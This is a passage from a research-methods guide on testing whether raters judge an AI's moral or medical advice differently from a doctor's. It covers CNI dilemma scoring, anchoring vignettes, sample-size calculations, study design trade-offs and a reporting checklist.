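Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave CNI dilemmas to six language models, which answered alone or after group discussion. Averaged over the models, discussion significantly raised approval only in cases like the third version (*p* = .045), where both the rule and the outcome favor acting. The researchers conclude that discussion made the models more sensitive to consequences (*C*) without changing their sensitivity to norms (*N*). This doesn't follow, because a rise in the third version alone widens its gap over the fourth, which indicates *C*, and its gap over the first, which indicates *N*, by the same amount.

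The model has other limits. When American participants retook the test after a month, their *C* and *N* scores correlated with their first scores at 0.81 and 0.84, but their *I* scores correlated at only 0.41. This is a problem for comparisons with machines, where inaction matters most. Rules against causing harm may also carry more weight than rules that require helping, yet the model uses a single *N* for both. The existing dilemmas, 24 in the original set and 48 in a later one, all concern harm and care, so they can't show whether people want more fairness from an AI.

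Liu and Liao object that the model assumes people consider consequences before norms. Their alternative, the CAN algorithm, uses simple averages:

*C* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂ + *p*₃ − *p*₄)/2

*N* = (*p*₃ − *p*₁ + *p*₄ − *p*₂)/2

*A* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄)/4

Here *A* is the overall preference for action. The two methods can disagree about *N*. In the CNI model, the last row of the table differs from the human row only in *C*, but the CAN algorithm's *N* also falls, from 0.28 to 0.23. Gawronski and Ng say that the methods almost always lead to the same conclusions if analysts account for the correlations between the CAN scores. The easiest safeguard is to report the four percentages, so that readers can apply either method.

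### 8. Check that scores mean the same thing

If raters answer several questions about each author, such as how honest, fair and caring they seem, the hospital can test for measurement invariance in three stages. First, it checks whether scores on the same questions rise and fall together under both labels. Then it checks whether the same improvement in how good an author seems overall raises the score on each question equally under both labels. Finally, it checks whether a doctor and an AI that seem equally good overall receive the same average score on each question. If the AI still scores a point lower for caring, the hospital should leave that question out of the comparison or report it separately.

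This test, like the usual checks for biased dilemmas, misses a fixed deduction, but the crossed labels in step 2 reveal it. The test is also harder to use when models fill in questionnaires about themselves. Jung and colleagues cite two studies in which models' answers to personality tests did not group into the traits found in people. They did not test for this grouping themselves because doing so requires a sample of individuals, and it is unclear what would count as such a sample for language models.

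Anchoring vignettes address possible differences in how raters use the same scale. Raters judge a few fixed descriptions as well as the real case, and researchers use the descriptions as reference points. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* gives an example from PISA 2012, an international survey of students. Students read about three teachers and rated how concerned each was about students' learning. One set homework every other day and always returned it before exams, another set it once a week and always returned it before exams, and the third set it once a week and never returned it before exams.

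The hospital could use a weak, a medium and a strong answer as anchors. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* converts each rating to a new scale from 1 to 7 based on where it falls among three anchors. A rating below the lowest anchor becomes 1, one equal to it becomes 2, one between the lowest and the middle anchor becomes 3, and so on.

Suppose one rater thinks a doctor wrote everything, and rates the anchors 2, 4 and 6 and the tested answer 5. Another rater thinks an AI wrote everything, and rates the anchors 3, 5 and 7 and the answer 6. Their original ratings of the answer differ by a point, but both raters put it between the medium and strong anchors, so both ratings convert to 5. The conversion is less clear when a rater gives two anchors the same score or puts them in the wrong order.

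The method assumes that raters understand the anchors in the same way and judge them on the same scale as the real case. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions with older people in eight African and Asian countries and found that neither held in comparisons between countries. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, add that written vignettes take up survey time and burden respondents.

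If raters giving moral ratings sincerely think that an answer is worse when an AI gives it, they will mark down the anchors too, and the conversion will remove the difference in standards along with the difference in scale use. Anchors therefore suit a hospital that wants to judge everyone by the same norm, but not a hospital that wants to know how the norms differ. For that purpose, a question with natural units may be better, such as "Out of 100 doctors' answers to this dilemma, how many would be worse than this one?"

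### How many raters this takes

Detecting *g* takes far more raters than detecting a simple preference, because *g* is a difference between two differences. Suppose raters give yes-or-no answers, about half say yes, and *n* different raters judge each of the four combinations of label and choice. Each answer has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the estimate of *g* has a variance of 4 × 0.25/*n* = 1/*n* and a standard error of 1/√*n*.

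For an 80% chance of finding a real difference with the usual 5% test, *g* has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. This gives

*n* = (2.8/*g*)²

| Size of *g* | Raters per combination | Total raters |
|---|---|---|
| 51 points | about 30 | about 120 |
| 20 points | 196 | 784 |
| 10 points | 784 | 3,136 |
| 5 points | 3,136 | 12,544 |

The first row shows the size of the wrongness result from 2015. With about 40 people per combination, that experiment could reliably detect only a *g* of 44 points or more. It would usually have missed a true difference of 10 points, and any significant result would have greatly exaggerated that difference.

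For some dilemmas, it is reasonable to assume that half of raters will say yes. Nonami, Ohtomo and colleagues (2026), in *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas*, asked 1,135 Japanese adults about sacrificing one person to save five. In the trolley case, 50.7% said the sacrifice was right, compared with 21.0% in the footbridge case. When only about 21% say yes, the variance is smaller, so about 520 raters per combination would be enough to detect an effect of 10 percentage points.

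Including the true author doubles the number of combinations to eight. The hospital can split the same 3,136 raters among all eight if it assumes that *g* is the same for the doctors' texts and the model's. Testing that assumption to within 10 points would take 12,544 raters.

Having each rater judge several answers saves money, but less than it seems, because one person's ratings tend to be similar. If each rater judges 10 answers and the correlation between those ratings is 0.2, the hospital needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many ratings. That comes to about 2,200 ratings per combination, from 220 raters instead of 784. The hospital also needs many dilemmas, because a result from three stories may not hold for others, even with thousands of raters.

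### Costs and compromises

The crossed design deceives raters about who wrote many of the answers. The hospital should tell them the truth afterwards and let them withdraw their ratings. It could avoid deception by asking raters to suppose that an AI gave the answer, but they may react less strongly to an imagined author. It could also use short answers that a doctor and the model both gave in nearly the same words, so that either label is true, but this won't work for detailed advice.

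Hiding the source can also lower ratings. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* ranked comments with no disclosure last, below those labelled as AI-written. High blind ratings also don't mean that people will want the product. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found this difference between ratings and choices. The hospital therefore needs a separate trial with accurate labels, real patients and a record of whether anyone follows the advice.

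The cases are artificial too. The CNI dilemmas draw on real events, but a rater reading four sentences about a virus is not responsible for a patient. Changing the deaths to stomach cramps separates the effect of outcomes on judgments from the effect of rules, but it can make that version of the dilemma less believable.

Few evaluators can afford all eight steps. With a small budget, it is best to state the standard, show identical answers under both labels, and afterwards ask raters whether they believed the answers came from a human or an AI. Asking enough raters one well-chosen question is more useful than asking forty people a dozen. The CNI dilemmas are worth adding if the hospital plans to explain why raters want different choices from an AI, and anchors can be left out until there is some sign that raters use the scale differently.

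### Reporting checklist

A report of the evaluation should give:

- the standard that the score reflects, and whether the model decided, advised or predicted
- the exact wording of the labels and questions
- who the human authors were, and what time and information they had
- the rule for selecting answers, their length, and any editing
- the average rating for each combination of author, label and choice, with *t*, *g* and their margins of error
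- what raters believed about the source under each label
- how many kinds of agent each rater judged, and in what order
- separate results for norms, wrongness and blame, including the number of raters who rejected the question
- the four percentages for any CNI dilemmas, and the results of any invariance tests or anchors
- the number of raters, ratings and dilemmas, and the smallest difference that the study could reliably detect
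- any deception, and what raters learned afterwards
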